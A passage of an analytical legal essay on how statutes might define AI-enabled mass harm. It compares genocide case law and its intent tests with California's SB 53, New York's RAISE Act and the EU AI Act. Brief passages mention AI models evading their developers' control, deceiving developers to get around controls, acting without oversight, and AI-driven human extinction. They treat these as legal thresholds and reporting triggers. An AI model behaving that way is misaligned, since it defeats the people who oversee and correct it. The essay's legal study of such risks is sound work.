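The protected group in that case was the Bosnian Muslims, and the part was the Muslim community of Srebrenica, which the judges put at about 40,000 people, including refugees. That was only around 2 per cent of the roughly 1.9 million Muslims counted in Bosnia's 1991 census, but the judges still considered it substantial. Srebrenica stood in the way of a continuous Serb territory. The UN had also declared it a "safe area", so destroying its Muslim community would show all Bosnian Muslims how vulnerable they were. The judges also took into account how far the perpetrators' control extended,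 because that limited whom they could destroy.

The defence pointed out that the Bosnian Serb forces had killed mainly men of military age and had moved the women and children out. Some 8,000 deaths would be a fifth of the community of 40,000. The judges replied that losing so many men could prevent the community from ever re-establishing itself, and they treated the killings as evidence of an intent to destroy the whole community. They found that genocide had taken place, although they held that Krstić himself had only assisted it.

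The weakness of substantiality is that the result depends on which part is compared with which whole. The same 40,000 people were 2 per cent of Bosnia's Muslims and 100 per cent of Srebrenica's. Uraz (2020), in *The Substantiality Requirement in Genocide Law and the Problem of Objective Identification*, traces the difficulty partly to this uncertainty about the relevant "whole" and "part", and partly to the vagueness of "substantial" itself.

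### Victims whom nobody chose

Both the group requirement and the test for "in part" assume that somebody selected the victims. Of the four test cases, only the army in Case D selects its victims. The pathogen in Case A spreads to whoever is nearby. The patients in Case B die because their hospitals depend on the same power grid, and the users in Case C die because they followed bad advice.

Harm can also fall heavily on one group without anyone targeting it. Suppose a medical model recommends a dose that is dangerous for people with a gene variant common in one ethnic group. Most of the dead would belong to that group, but a law modelled on Article II would not apply, because nobody intended to destroy the group. Under a law that protected everyone, the harm would be measured by the number of deaths.

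A definition of AI-enabled mass harm should therefore protect "any person". The phrase "any civilian population", from the law on crimes against humanity, covers more people than the Convention's four groups, but it is meant to distinguish civilians from fighters in an attack. That distinction should not matter here, because an epidemic that starts in an army barracks is just as catastrophic. Legislators who want to mark the special wrong in Case D can make targeting a group grounds for a heavier sentence.

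The drafter also has to decide whether deaths abroad count. SB 53's definition doesn't require victims to be in California, which makes sense because people can use software anywhere and pathogens cross borders.

### Would killing everyone be genocide?

Human extinction is the most demanding threshold a law could set for the number of victims. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that extinction in the strict biological sense means that no human being is left alive, so a catastrophe that killed billions would not qualify if anyone survived. A statute that applied only to "extinction" would not cover almost any of the disasters its drafters feared.

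The argument for classifying an attempt to kill everyone as genocide is that humanity contains every national, ethnical, racial and religious group. Someone who makes such an attempt intends a result in which all of those groups are gone, and the Convention has no exception for people who destroy several groups at once.

Someone who tries to kill everyone arguably does not commit genocide, because he does not choose his victims for their membership of a group, as the words "as such" require. Humanity is also not on the Convention's closed list of protected groups. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists motives for deliberate extinction that include revenge for past evils, making room for AI, ending human suffering and the feeling of power over others. All of these are aimed at the species, so a court bound to strict interpretation would probably acquit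 him of genocide. But it might convict a man who wanted to wipe out one ethnic group and released a plague knowing it would kill everybody else too.

**Crimes against humanity** fit better than genocide, since the victims can be any civilian population. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) says that human extinction by AI would "likely" be a crime against humanity, and leaves open whether it would be genocide. This is persuasive if a government or an organised group carries out the killing. But a lone person who kills with a pathogen may not be acting under the state or organisational policy that the Rome Statute requires, and an accident would not be the attack that it also requires. If AI systems killed everyone on their own initiative, the ICC would have no defendant, because it tries only human beings.

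The philosopher Larry May argues that an international crime harms humanity only when the perpetrator attacks people for characteristics they share with a group, such as their ethnicity. His theory would exclude extinction because an attack on everyone singles out no one. McKinnon (2017), in *Endangering Humanity*, replies that nobody chooses to have their basic rights violated, so every such attack forces people into a group they would not have joined, the victims. She would drop May's condition and ask only whether the violation of basic rights is widespread or systematic. Her view is better because May's would protect groups within humanity but not humanity as a whole.

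*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes making "omnicide", the intentional destruction of humanity, a separate crime from genocide and crimes against humanity. It calls for a special convention because new technologies could let many states and private actors each cause human extinction on their own.

No court would exist to try such a crime once it was complete, so the law would have to cover attempts or the creation of danger. McKinnon takes this approach with her proposed crime of "postericide", which is intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". She compares it to drunk driving, which is an offence even if the driver gets home safely. In her account, humanity is near extinction when a process is under way that would kill everyone if it continued. A head count alone could mislead, because our ancestors may have numbered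 only 2,000 to 5,000 at one time and still survived. McKinnon concedes that the new crime might further strain the fragile system of international law, or drive the people responsible to hide what they are doing.

A legal definition doesn't need a separate harm threshold for extinction, because extinction exceeds every threshold in the AI laws so far. A separate offence for extinction would be useful mainly for punishing preparation.

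### The threshold in California and New York

SB 53 regulates frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computational operations. Its central term is "catastrophic risk". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. One is the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident, a condition that matters most for slow harm, and the incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

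- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not count as lost property.

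The definition covers more than bodily harm. If AI agents acting on their own stole the savings of ten million people, an average loss of just over $100 each would be enough, because "property" includes intangible property and theft is on the list. But the law would probably not apply if a small group used AI to take over a government without hurting anyone.

SB 53 became narrower as it moved through the legislature. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes that the bill's sponsors made to meet opponents' concerns. They added the exclusions for public information, federal activity and share values, and folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". The final law requires the state's technology department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier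 model" and "frontier developer". It requires no such review of "catastrophic risk", so the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion will stay the same unless legislators change them on their own initiative.

An early print of New York's RAISE Act, published by the State Senate, defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. It did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The developer's activities had to cause or "materially enable" the harm, through either a weapon of mass destruction or a model that acted with limited human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities counted only if they had made it substantially easier or more likely.

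Later wording was stricter about causation. It required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in it. In Case A, a company could have argued that mass murder is never the probable consequence of releasing a chatbot. Gluck explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 dropped both tests and has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. New York thus lowered the number of victims required and made the causal link easier to prove, but it accepted California's exclusions and its single-incident rule.

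Both definitions are state law, which Congress can displace. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Later that year, on 11 December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal statute to override many of them. The order did not displace either definition, because only an act of Congress or a court ruling could do that. Anyone relying on the two laws, rather than just borrowing their wording, should check for later federal legislation and rulings.

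### The European Union's two definitions

The EU's AI Act (2024) has no equivalent of the 50-person threshold. It uses one term for harm a model might cause and another for harm that has happened.

Under the EU AI Act, "systemic risk" is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must also be able to spread widely through the products and services built on the model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but it sets no minimum number of victims.

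A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one death, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights.

| Definition | Who can be a victim | How much harm | How it must arise |
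|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention, Article II | Members of four kinds of group | No minimum, but the part targeted must be substantial | Five listed acts, by any method |
| SB 53, and RAISE as signed | Anyone | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | A single incident involving one of three model behaviours |
| RAISE, early print | Anyone | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | A weapon of mass destruction, or crime-like conduct by a model |
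| EU "systemic risk" | The public or society as a whole | Significant impact | Capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models |
| EU "serious incident" | Anyone | One death, or another listed harm | An incident or malfunction of an AI system |

The European terms cover more of the test cases. The bad advice in Case C fits none of SB 53's behaviours but is plausibly a systemic risk to public health. But developers have to guess what a regulator will call "significant". The one-death threshold for a serious incident doesn't help define mass harm either, and it works only because the main consequence of such an incident is a duty to report it.

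### Counting victims or judging gravity

A numerical threshold is easy to apply after a disaster. A court can count 51 victims without deciding whether they were a "substantial" part of a group, and a defendant can see where the line was. This is a strong reason to use one in a criminal offence.

A numerical threshold is less helpful in a law about risk. Before a release, a developer can judge whether a model could help someone start an epidemic or shut down a power grid, but not whether it might contribute to 45 deaths or 60. The developer's judgment would be the same if the threshold were 20 or 200. The number in SB 53 is mostly useful as a guide to the order of magnitude of harm that developers should worry about.

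Any numerical threshold is also arbitrary at its edges. SB 53's threshold covers an incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody, but not one that kills 50. Summaries can easily be less precise. Gluck gives the threshold as "50+", and the synopsis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions more than 50 deaths but not the injuries. Inflation would also reduce the real value of the $1 billion threshold, so the law would gradually cover smaller disasters. At 3 per cent a year, $1 billion loses half its value in about 24 years.

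A fixed number also doesn't account for what a loss means to the community that suffers it. If a chemical release killed all 45 inhabitants of a remote village, SB 53's threshold would exclude it, but the judges in *Krstić* would have asked what the village's destruction meant for the larger group. A drafter could also cover the destruction of most of a community, whatever the number of deaths, and define "community" by place of residence to avoid the disputes over identity that arose in Darfur.

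Near misses are the hardest problem for a threshold based on results. Suppose the police in Case A arrest the man an hour before he releases the pathogen. Nobody has died, but the model and its developer have done the same things they would have done if 4,000 people had died. Genocide law can deal with this case because it punishes attempts and depends on what the perpetrator intended. SB 53 can deal with it in part because it defines a risk rather than a result.

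The law is weaker on near misses. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this restriction among the concessions to opponents. The main exception is that developers must report a model that deceives them to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The early print from the New York State Senate went further and made the theft or escape of a model's weights reportable whenever it was demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm.

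The early New York wording is better for reporting, because the authorities still have time to act when a stolen model has not yet hurt anyone.

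## What specific intent requires and how courts prove it

The Genocide Convention doesn't need a minimum death toll because its requirement of specific intent excludes almost every killing. People who aim to destroy a group seldom write that down, so courts usually infer the aim from what the accused and those around him did.

### Specific intent, motive, knowledge and premeditation

Genocide requires specific intent in addition to the intent to commit the listed act. In *Jelisić*, one of the Yugoslavia tribunal's first genocide cases, the appeal judges wrote that the perpetrator "seeks to achieve" the destruction of the group.

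Leaders and soldiers may have different intentions. Just Security's *Genocide and Intent to Kill Revisited* considers leaders who mean to destroy a group and steer their troops toward indiscriminate attacks. The troops may act with extreme indifference to human life rather than a direct wish to kill, and the Yugoslavia and Cambodia tribunals have accepted such indifference as enough for the killing itself. For the killing to be genocide, someone must still intend to destroy the group, and in this example the leaders do.

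Someone can have genocidal intent while acting from a motive other than hatred. The *Jelisić* appeal judges gave money, political advantage and power as examples.

Knowledge is harder to separate from intent. A lorry driver who takes prisoners to an execution site may know that his commanders are destroying a group but drive only because he is afraid to refuse. Ordinary criminal law often treats people as intending a result if they are virtually certain it will happen. Under the prevailing view of genocide, however, the driver's knowledge can make him liable for assisting the crime but not for committing it.

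Genocide doesn't require long premeditation either. The trial judges in *Krstić* accepted that an operation may begin with one goal and only later aim to destroy a group. They found that the plan to execute the men of Srebrenica was formed only after the town had fallen, within days of the killings. A plan is not an element of the crime, although evidence of one would help a prosecutor prove intent.

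### Akayesu, Jelisić and Krstić

Jean-Paul Akayesu was mayor of Taba, a commune in central Rwanda where at least 2,000 Tutsi were killed between April and June 1994. At first he tried to keep the killers out. On 18 April he attended a meeting with the interim government, and the next day he told a crowd to eliminate the enemy's accomplices, knowing his listeners would take this to mean the Tutsi. The Rwanda tribunal convicted him of genocide in 1998 and sentenced him to life in prison.

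The judges thought that intent was difficult or even impossible to determine directly without a confession, so they listed facts from which a court could infer it. These included other crimes systematically directed against the same group, even if other people committed them, the scale and nature of the atrocities in the region, and the deliberate choice of victims from one group while others were spared. Inferring a man's intent from other people's crimes is risky because he can join a genocidal campaign for reasons of his own, but in Akayesu's case the judges also had his speech as evidence.

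Goran Jelisić murdered prisoners in the Bosnian town of Brčko in May 1992. He called himself the "Serb Adolf", and one witness said he claimed to need twenty or thirty executions before his morning coffee. He pleaded guilty to 13 murders, among other crimes, and received 40 years in prison, but in 1999 the trial judges acquitted him of genocide. They accepted that one person acting alone could in theory commit genocide, but they were not satisfied that there had been a wider plan to destroy the Muslims of Brčko. They also thought Jelisić had killed arbitrarily, because he had let some prisoners go, in one case after making the man play Russian roulette.

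In 2001 the appeal judges disagreed with much of this. They held that a reasonable court could have convicted Jelisić of genocide on the evidence and treated his few acts of mercy as aberrations. But they declined to order a new trial, so the acquittal stood. *Jelisić* is therefore weak authority for the idea that a man who kills at random can't have genocidal intent.

Radislav Krstić, the general in the Srebrenica case, commanded the Drina Corps of the Bosnian Serb army. The trial judges convicted him in 2001 of committing genocide with others and sentenced him to 46 years. In 2004 the appeal judges found that he had known that some members of the army's Main Staff meant to destroy the Muslims of Srebrenica, and that he had let them use his troops and equipment. They did not find that he shared this aim. He had, for instance, ordered that no harm come to the civilians being bused out of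 the area. The judges therefore reduced his conviction to aiding and abetting genocide, and his sentence to 35 years.

They also held that a court can infer genocidal intent without identifying precisely which individuals had it. That helps a prosecutor who can show that an organisation's leadership had the aim but can't say who in the leadership first proposed it, though it doesn't help to convict a particular leader of committing genocide.

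### Greenawalt's case for knowledge

In his 1999 article *Rethinking Genocidal Intent*, published before the *Krstić* judgments, the legal scholar Alexander Greenawalt questioned the requirement of a personal aim. He proposed that a person who commits one of the listed acts should be guilty of genocide if he acts in furtherance of a campaign against a protected group and knows that the campaign's goal or manifest effect is to destroy the group in whole or in part. For someone acting outside such a campaign, he would still require proof of a purpose to destroy the group in whole or in part.

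Greenawalt argued that the 1948 drafters had not settled what "intent" meant, and that a strict reading gives subordinates an easy excuse. A soldier can admit he knew the killings were meant to destroy a group but say he was only following orders. *Akayesu* contains some support for the knowledge-based reading, because the judges wrote that an offender is culpable if he "knew or should have known" that his act would destroy a group. But "should have known" is a negligence standard, which goes further than Greenawalt did.

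His view is appealing in a case like that of Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in a Bosnian Serb unit who estimated that he had personally shot about 70 men from Srebrenica at a farm in July 1995. Erdemović said he had objected and that his commander had told him to join the victims if he felt sorry for them. The prosecutor did not charge him with genocide, and he eventually received a five-year sentence for a war crime. If such a man knew the purpose of the executions, it seems odd to say that he only assisted the genocide when he did the shooting.

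Critics reply that the distinction in *Krstić* already deals with people who know of others' genocidal intent but do not share it. They can be punished for assisting, while the law reserves its gravest label for those who intend to destroy the group. If knowledge were enough, a general who planned the destruction and a frightened conscript who knew of the plan would be guilty of the same crime, and a judge could distinguish between them only in sentencing.

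Claus Kress, a German scholar of criminal law, has defended the knowledge-based reading on a more practical ground. He argues that a low-ranking soldier can't realistically expect to destroy a group by his own acts. The soldier's intent makes sense only in relation to a collective goal, and his own mental state is knowledge of that goal. Kress later sat in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* as an ad hoc judge, whom one party appoints for a single case.

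Kress's point is persuasive for subordinates, but the tribunals have not adopted it. Even if they had, more people could be found guilty, but only after someone had proved that a destructive campaign existed.

### The only reasonable inference

The International Court of Justice decides whether a state committed genocide. Because a state has no mind to examine, the judges look for a general plan or, if they find none, a pattern in what the state's forces did. They accept a pattern as proof only if genocidal intent is the only inference a court could reasonably draw from it.

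This rule comes from Bosnia's case against Serbia. Bosnia argued that years of killings, rapes, sieges and detention camps across the country revealed a single aim. As Blanchard (2026) recounts in *Intervening to Make an Inference*, the judges ruled in 2007 that, to prove genocidal intent, a pattern of conduct had to be one that "could only point to" it. Bosnia also relied on the strategic goals that Bosnian Serb leaders had adopted in 1992, the first of which was to separate from the other two national communities. The judges thought expulsion could have achieved that separation. They found the necessary intent only at Srebrenica, and they did not attribute that genocide to Serbia.

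In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the judges added the word "reasonably" to the test for inferring intent, so a respondent state could no longer defeat a claim by offering an explanation that was merely possible. Croatia still lost. The judges accepted that Serb forces had killed and seriously injured many Croats, but concluded that they had mainly wanted to drive Croats out of territory they meant to keep. The judges also concluded that the men murdered after the town of Vukovar fell were killed as punishment, because Serb forces saw them as military enemies. The court also rejected Serbia's counterclaim over Croatia's 1995 offensive.

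The test is much stricter than asking which explanation is more likely. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that an army wanted to destroy a group and a 30 per cent chance that it only wanted to expel it. Destruction is more likely, but expulsion is still a reasonable explanation, so the judge must find that genocide has not been proved. Criminal courts treat circumstantial evidence similarly, because a reasonable innocent explanation leaves a reasonable doubt.

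The proof required also depends on the stage of a case. In 2009, judges at the International Criminal Court refused to include genocide in the first arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar Al Bashir, partly because genocidal intent was not the only reasonable conclusion from the prosecutor's evidence. The appeal judges reversed that decision in 2010 because an arrest warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime, and the lower court had in effect demanded the proof needed for a conviction.

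Critics thought the ICJ's version of the test would rarely allow a state to be held responsible. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026), published six months before the Myanmar judgment, describes the test and the court's demand for "fully conclusive" evidence as designed to keep genocide findings rare. Blanchard notes that many states intervened in the pending genocide cases to ask for a less restrictive approach. Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands jointly argued in the Myanmar case that judges should weigh genocidal intent only against alternatives that the evidence reasonably supports.

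### How the court found intent in The Gambia v. Myanmar

The Gambia's case concerned the Myanmar army's "clearance operations" in northern Rakhine State in 2017. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to the judgment and the joint dissent, the judges found support for an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh, and destruction affected about 392 villages. Klasfeld (2026), in *The Rewind*, adds that the court credited evidence that 1,834 women and girls were raped. The judges held that Myanmar's forces had committed three of the four kinds of genocidal act The Gambia alleged.

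The Gambia could not show the court an order to destroy the Rohingya. *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, by the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, explains that The Gambia's lawyers built their argument on the indicators from the Croatian case: the scale, nature and gravity of the acts, and the specific targeting of the group. Much of the evidence came from UN investigators. Milanovic reports in EJIL: Talk! that the judges were somewhat cautious about the UN fact-finding mission because it had used a lower standard of proof than theirs, but they considered its methods rigorous. They gave considerable weight to reports from the UN's investigative body for Myanmar, which had collected evidence to the criminal standard.

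The majority sorted the signs of intent into four groups in paragraphs 390 to 437 of the judgment. The table's evidence comes mainly from deHahn's *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (2026). The last column addresses whether a plan to expel the Rohingya, without destroying them, might have produced the same facts.

| Factor | Evidence the majority used | Could expulsion explain it? |
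|---|---|---|
| General context | Discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations and forced displacement | Yes. Governments also degrade a minority to make it leave |
| Selective targeting | Destruction of Rohingya villages beside untouched non-Rohingya areas, and resettlement of other communities on the land | Yes. Expulsion is selective too, and resettlement makes it permanent |
| Attacks on the group's foundations | Widespread sexual violence, and the targeting of children | Partly. Terror makes people flee, but killing infants goes beyond removing them |
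| System and scale | Organised operations that killed about 1.2 per cent of the Rohingya in the country and displaced hundreds of thousands | Partly. Most Rohingya survived, but the army killed thousands |

The International Court of Justice took both factors from trials of individuals and applied them to a state. Its wording of the first, "general context, including the perpetration of other culpable acts systematically directed against the group", is almost exactly that of *Akayesu*. The idea of acts that violate a group's foundations goes back to a 1996 decision of the Yugoslavia tribunal about the Bosnian Serb leaders Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić.

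The number of deaths cannot explain why The Gambia won and Croatia lost. In 2015 the judges said that even the 12,500 deaths Croatia alleged were few compared with the size of the part of the group that Serb forces had targeted. That part had 1.7 to 1.8 million members, so the alleged deaths were about 0.7 per cent of it. The figure for the Rohingya, 1.2 per cent, is higher, but not dramatically. The kind of violence and its targets must have counted for more. According to deHahn, the court found that the targeting of children was hard to explain by anything except their membership of the group. Some witnesses had seen soldiers take infants from their mothers and throw them into a river.

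### Counter-insurgency, displacement and punishment

After listing the signs of intent, the majority examined the other explanations in paragraphs 444 to 468. Myanmar argued that its forces had been fighting the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, an armed group that had attacked police and army posts. The judges accepted that the attacks took place but rejected the rest of the explanation because many features of the operations were "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter ..." (quoted in *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*).

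The facts made it unusually hard for Myanmar to explain the violence as only a fight against insurgents. Milanovic notes in EJIL: Talk! that most of the victims were already in the army's power when soldiers killed them, so the heat of battle could not account for their deaths. In *Genocide, in all the circumstances*, the legal commentator David Allen Green highlights the finding that security forces systematically shot at Rohingya who were running away. An army that only wanted to defeat insurgents would have had little reason to shoot at people who were fleeing, or to build over their villages afterwards.

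A security purpose would not have been a complete defence anyway. At the January hearings, Philippe Sands, one of The Gambia's lawyers, argued that Myanmar might have had both a counter-terrorism motive for some of its actions and a genocidal intent (The National, *Rohingya targeted for destruction*, 2026).

Displacement was a stronger alternative explanation. Just Security's *Proving Genocide* recounts that Myanmar argued in an earlier proceeding that the facts were consistent with an intent to deport the Rohingya rather than destroy them. Myanmar then seemed to be moving to the counter-terrorism argument, and the article suggests that this change might decide the case. A government has reason to avoid the displacement argument, since deporting a population is itself a grave crime.

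The six dissenting judges had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. But they thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation of the facts, so an intent to destroy the Rohingya was not the only reasonable one. In their view, soldiers could have killed and raped to make everyone else leave, or to take revenge on a whole population for the insurgents' attacks. The court had accepted both kinds of explanation in the Croatian case.

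Green argues that even a policy of expulsion would not explain the shooting of fleeing people or the replacement of their villages. He is right about the shooting, because those people were already leaving. Replacing the villages seems to fit expulsion at least as well as destruction, since a government that wants people gone for good has good reason to give their land to others. The dissenters could also point out that about 70 people reached Bangladesh for every person the army killed. The majority could answer that the perpetrators at Srebrenica also moved thousands of women and children out, and the Yugoslavia tribunal still found genocide.

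Evidence that an army wanted to expel a group does not show that expulsion was all it wanted. To find genocide, judges have to rule out only the possibility that the army aimed to displace the group but not to destroy it. Proof of ethnic cleansing therefore does not settle whether the army intended to destroy the group, although it often makes the absence of that intent more plausible.

Six of the fifteen experienced judges found another explanation reasonable, which makes it hard to be completely confident that only one was. The majority had to conclude that their colleagues' reading of the evidence was unreasonable. A legislature that copied the test into a criminal statute should expect similar disagreements, even where everybody agrees on what happened.

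### Did the test change?

Commentators agree that the judgment is historic but disagree about whether it changed the law. Milanovic finds that the court still required "fully conclusive" evidence, although Judge Hilary Charlesworth had invited her colleagues to reconsider that standard. In his EJIL: Talk! article, he treats it as practically identical to proof beyond reasonable doubt. He sees innovations in the judgment but describes them as developments of earlier case law rather than departures from it.

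Klamberg writes that both sides of the court accepted the distinction between the only reasonable inference and the only intent, but disagreed about which inferences the facts allowed. He wants courts to use a clearer method, in which judges first ask whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation and then whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent. For example, the evidence may support collective punishment as an explanation without excluding genocidal intent, because an army can punish a group by destroying it.

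Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, are much more critical. They see a "new approach" that makes it hard to tell genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and they doubt that this blurring will strengthen the Convention's protection. The majority's list of factors partly supports their concern. Discriminatory laws, selective attacks and systematic violence are also typical of persecution and deportation, so a court that infers an intent to destroy from them needs something more to distinguish genocide from those crimes.

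The two accounts are compatible. The test's wording stayed the same, but the judges in 2026 seem to have been less willing to end their inquiry once they had found a plan to displace people. One case is not enough to establish how far this shift goes, because the killing of people in custody and in flight made Myanmar's position worse than most. The court will have to apply the test again in South Africa's case against Israel, where most of the deaths occurred during hostilities.

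The court could have made a larger change by reconsidering what "destroy" means. Before the ruling, Deen-Racsmány urged the judges to do so in *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"*. She points out that they had taken the requirement of physical or biological destruction from criminal tribunals, which must interpret offences strictly. A court deciding whether a state broke a treaty does not have to follow that rule. In 2018 the UN fact-finding mission had concluded that soldiers used sexual violence partly to weaken the social cohesion of the Rohingya and break down their way of life. Under the prevailing definition, an intent to do only those things is not genocidal.

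Her argument is useful to anyone who wants to use one definition of AI-enabled mass harm in both criminal trials and civil claims. Judges who have read a phrase narrowly to protect defendants from prison may apply the same reading in civil cases. A statute can prevent this by defining the mental element separately for criminal punishment and civil liability.

### Why AI harm nearly always has another explanation

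A company that releases a dangerous model has an obvious motive, which is to make money, and it may also want to get ahead of a competitor. A prosecutor who had to infer a wish to destroy people from the release would nearly always lose, because the commercial motive fully explains it. Nothing in Case A (the released pathogen) or Case C (the slightly harmful advice) suggests that the developer wanted anybody dead. In Case B (the failed power grid), no human made the decision that a court would have to explain.

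A lower standard of proof would not help in these cases. Judges would acquit the developers even if they only had to decide which explanation was more likely, because the commercial one is almost certainly true. The obstacle is the definition, so better evidence would not lead to a conviction. Greenawalt's reading would not cover the developer in Case C either, because that developer may know the death rate but is not taking part in a campaign against a group.

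Case D is different because the army does want to destroy the ethnic group, and the difficulty is proving it. The army will say its system picked out insurgents. Prosecutors can test this claim if they obtain the system and its data. An expert could change the recorded ethnicity of the people on the list, along with details that reveal it, such as surname and home district, and run the system again to see whose names disappear. The judges in the Myanmar case had to infer selection from burned villages that stood next to intact ones.

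Such a result would prove little beyond selective targeting. An army that wrongly believed every man in the group was a potential insurgent might produce the same list. The prosecutor would need further evidence that fighting insurgents was not the whole aim, such as proof that the list included small children or that commanders ordered more names after armed resistance had ended. All of this evidence depends on the army having kept its records, which a law on military AI could require.

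The company that supplied the army also has a commercial explanation, but a supplier's guilt depends on what it knew. In the 1980s the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Iraq large quantities of a chemical used to make mustard gas, and Iraqi forces used the gas against Kurds. In 2005 a court in The Hague found that the attacks on the Kurds were genocide. It acquitted van Anraat of complicity in genocide because it could not establish that he had known of the genocidal intent, but convicted him of complicity in war crimes even though he had sold the chemical for profit. He was sentenced to 15 years, which the appeal court later raised to 17. By the same reasoning, the supplier in Case D could be guilty of assisting genocide if it knew what the army's lists were for, while an analyst who approved the lists without knowing could not.

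A drafter who wants a separate offence for cases like D could write Klamberg's distinction into the text by stating that a commercial, military or security purpose does not in itself exclude an intent to destroy. A defendant could then no longer win simply by proving that he also had another purpose. The clause would not affect the developers in the other three cases, because their only purpose was commercial.

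## Choosing a mental element for harm that nobody aimed at

Specific intent leaves out the developers in Cases A, B and C, because none of them wanted anyone to die. A legislature that wants to hold such developers responsible has to choose a less demanding mental element.

### From purpose down to strict liability

Most legal systems rank mental elements by how much blame they imply and how hard they are to prove. The usual ranks, from most to least demanding, are purpose, knowledge, recklessness, negligence and strict liability, although the names vary between countries. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws on English law and the Model Penal Code, an American text that many US states have adapted.

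An invented example shows the differences. Three days before a company is due to release a model, a safety tester sends the chief executive a memo. He writes that the model gave him better help with a pathogen than any textbook would, and he estimates a 5 per cent chance that somebody will use the model to start an epidemic. He asks for three months to fix the problem. The company releases the model on schedule, the events of Case A follow, and 4,000 people die. The chief executive stands trial for the deaths.

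| Mental element | What the prosecutor must prove | Does the memo help? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | She wanted the deaths, for their own sake or as a means to something else | No |
| Knowledge | She was aware that deaths were practically certain | No, because 5 per cent is far from certain |
| Recklessness | She was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably | Yes, if she read it |
| Negligence | A reasonable chief executive would have noticed the risk and not taken it | Yes, even if she never opened it |
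| Strict liability | The model materially contributed to the deaths | It isn't needed |

**Purpose** doesn't depend on how likely the result is. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still acts with purpose if he hits. The man who released the pathogen therefore acted with purpose even if he doubted that the disease would spread. The chief executive did not, because she only wanted to gain customers.

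**Knowledge** covers side effects. Ashton quotes an English Law Commission example in which a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. English law lets a jury treat this knowledge as intention.

A knowledge standard works badly for harm that is visible only in statistics. The developer in Case C can be practically certain that about 200 people will die each year. The chief executive ignored a warning and took a 5 per cent chance of 4,000 deaths, which is also 200 deaths on average. Read literally, a knowledge standard would cover the developer and every large car maker, but not the chief executive.

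**Recklessness** fits her case better. The memo is good evidence that she knew of the risk, but she can still argue that taking the risk was reasonable, perhaps because the 5 per cent figure was one tester's guess and his colleagues disagreed.

A standard that depends on awareness also gives companies a reason to avoid warnings. The company could tell its testers not to write such memos, or never run the test. Courts have a partial remedy called wilful blindness. Ashton notes that in some circumstances they treat a person who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if she had known it.

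**Negligence** removes more of this incentive, because the court asks what a reasonable developer would have noticed and done. But the court has to decide what is reasonable in an industry whose practices change every few months, so it could convict an honest engineer for failing to meet a standard that nobody had written down at the time.

Under **strict liability**, a company that did everything right would still be responsible for the 4,000 deaths. That may be fair for compensation, since the victims' families would otherwise bear the loss, but it is much harder to defend as a reason to send someone to prison.

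One offence can combine several of these elements. The chief executive intended to release the model but was at most reckless about the deaths. A statute should therefore state the mental element separately for the act and for its result.

### Article 30 of the Rome Statute

The ICC's Rome Statute sets its default mental element near the top of this ranking. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless the Statute provides otherwise. To be guilty, a person must mean to cause the result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

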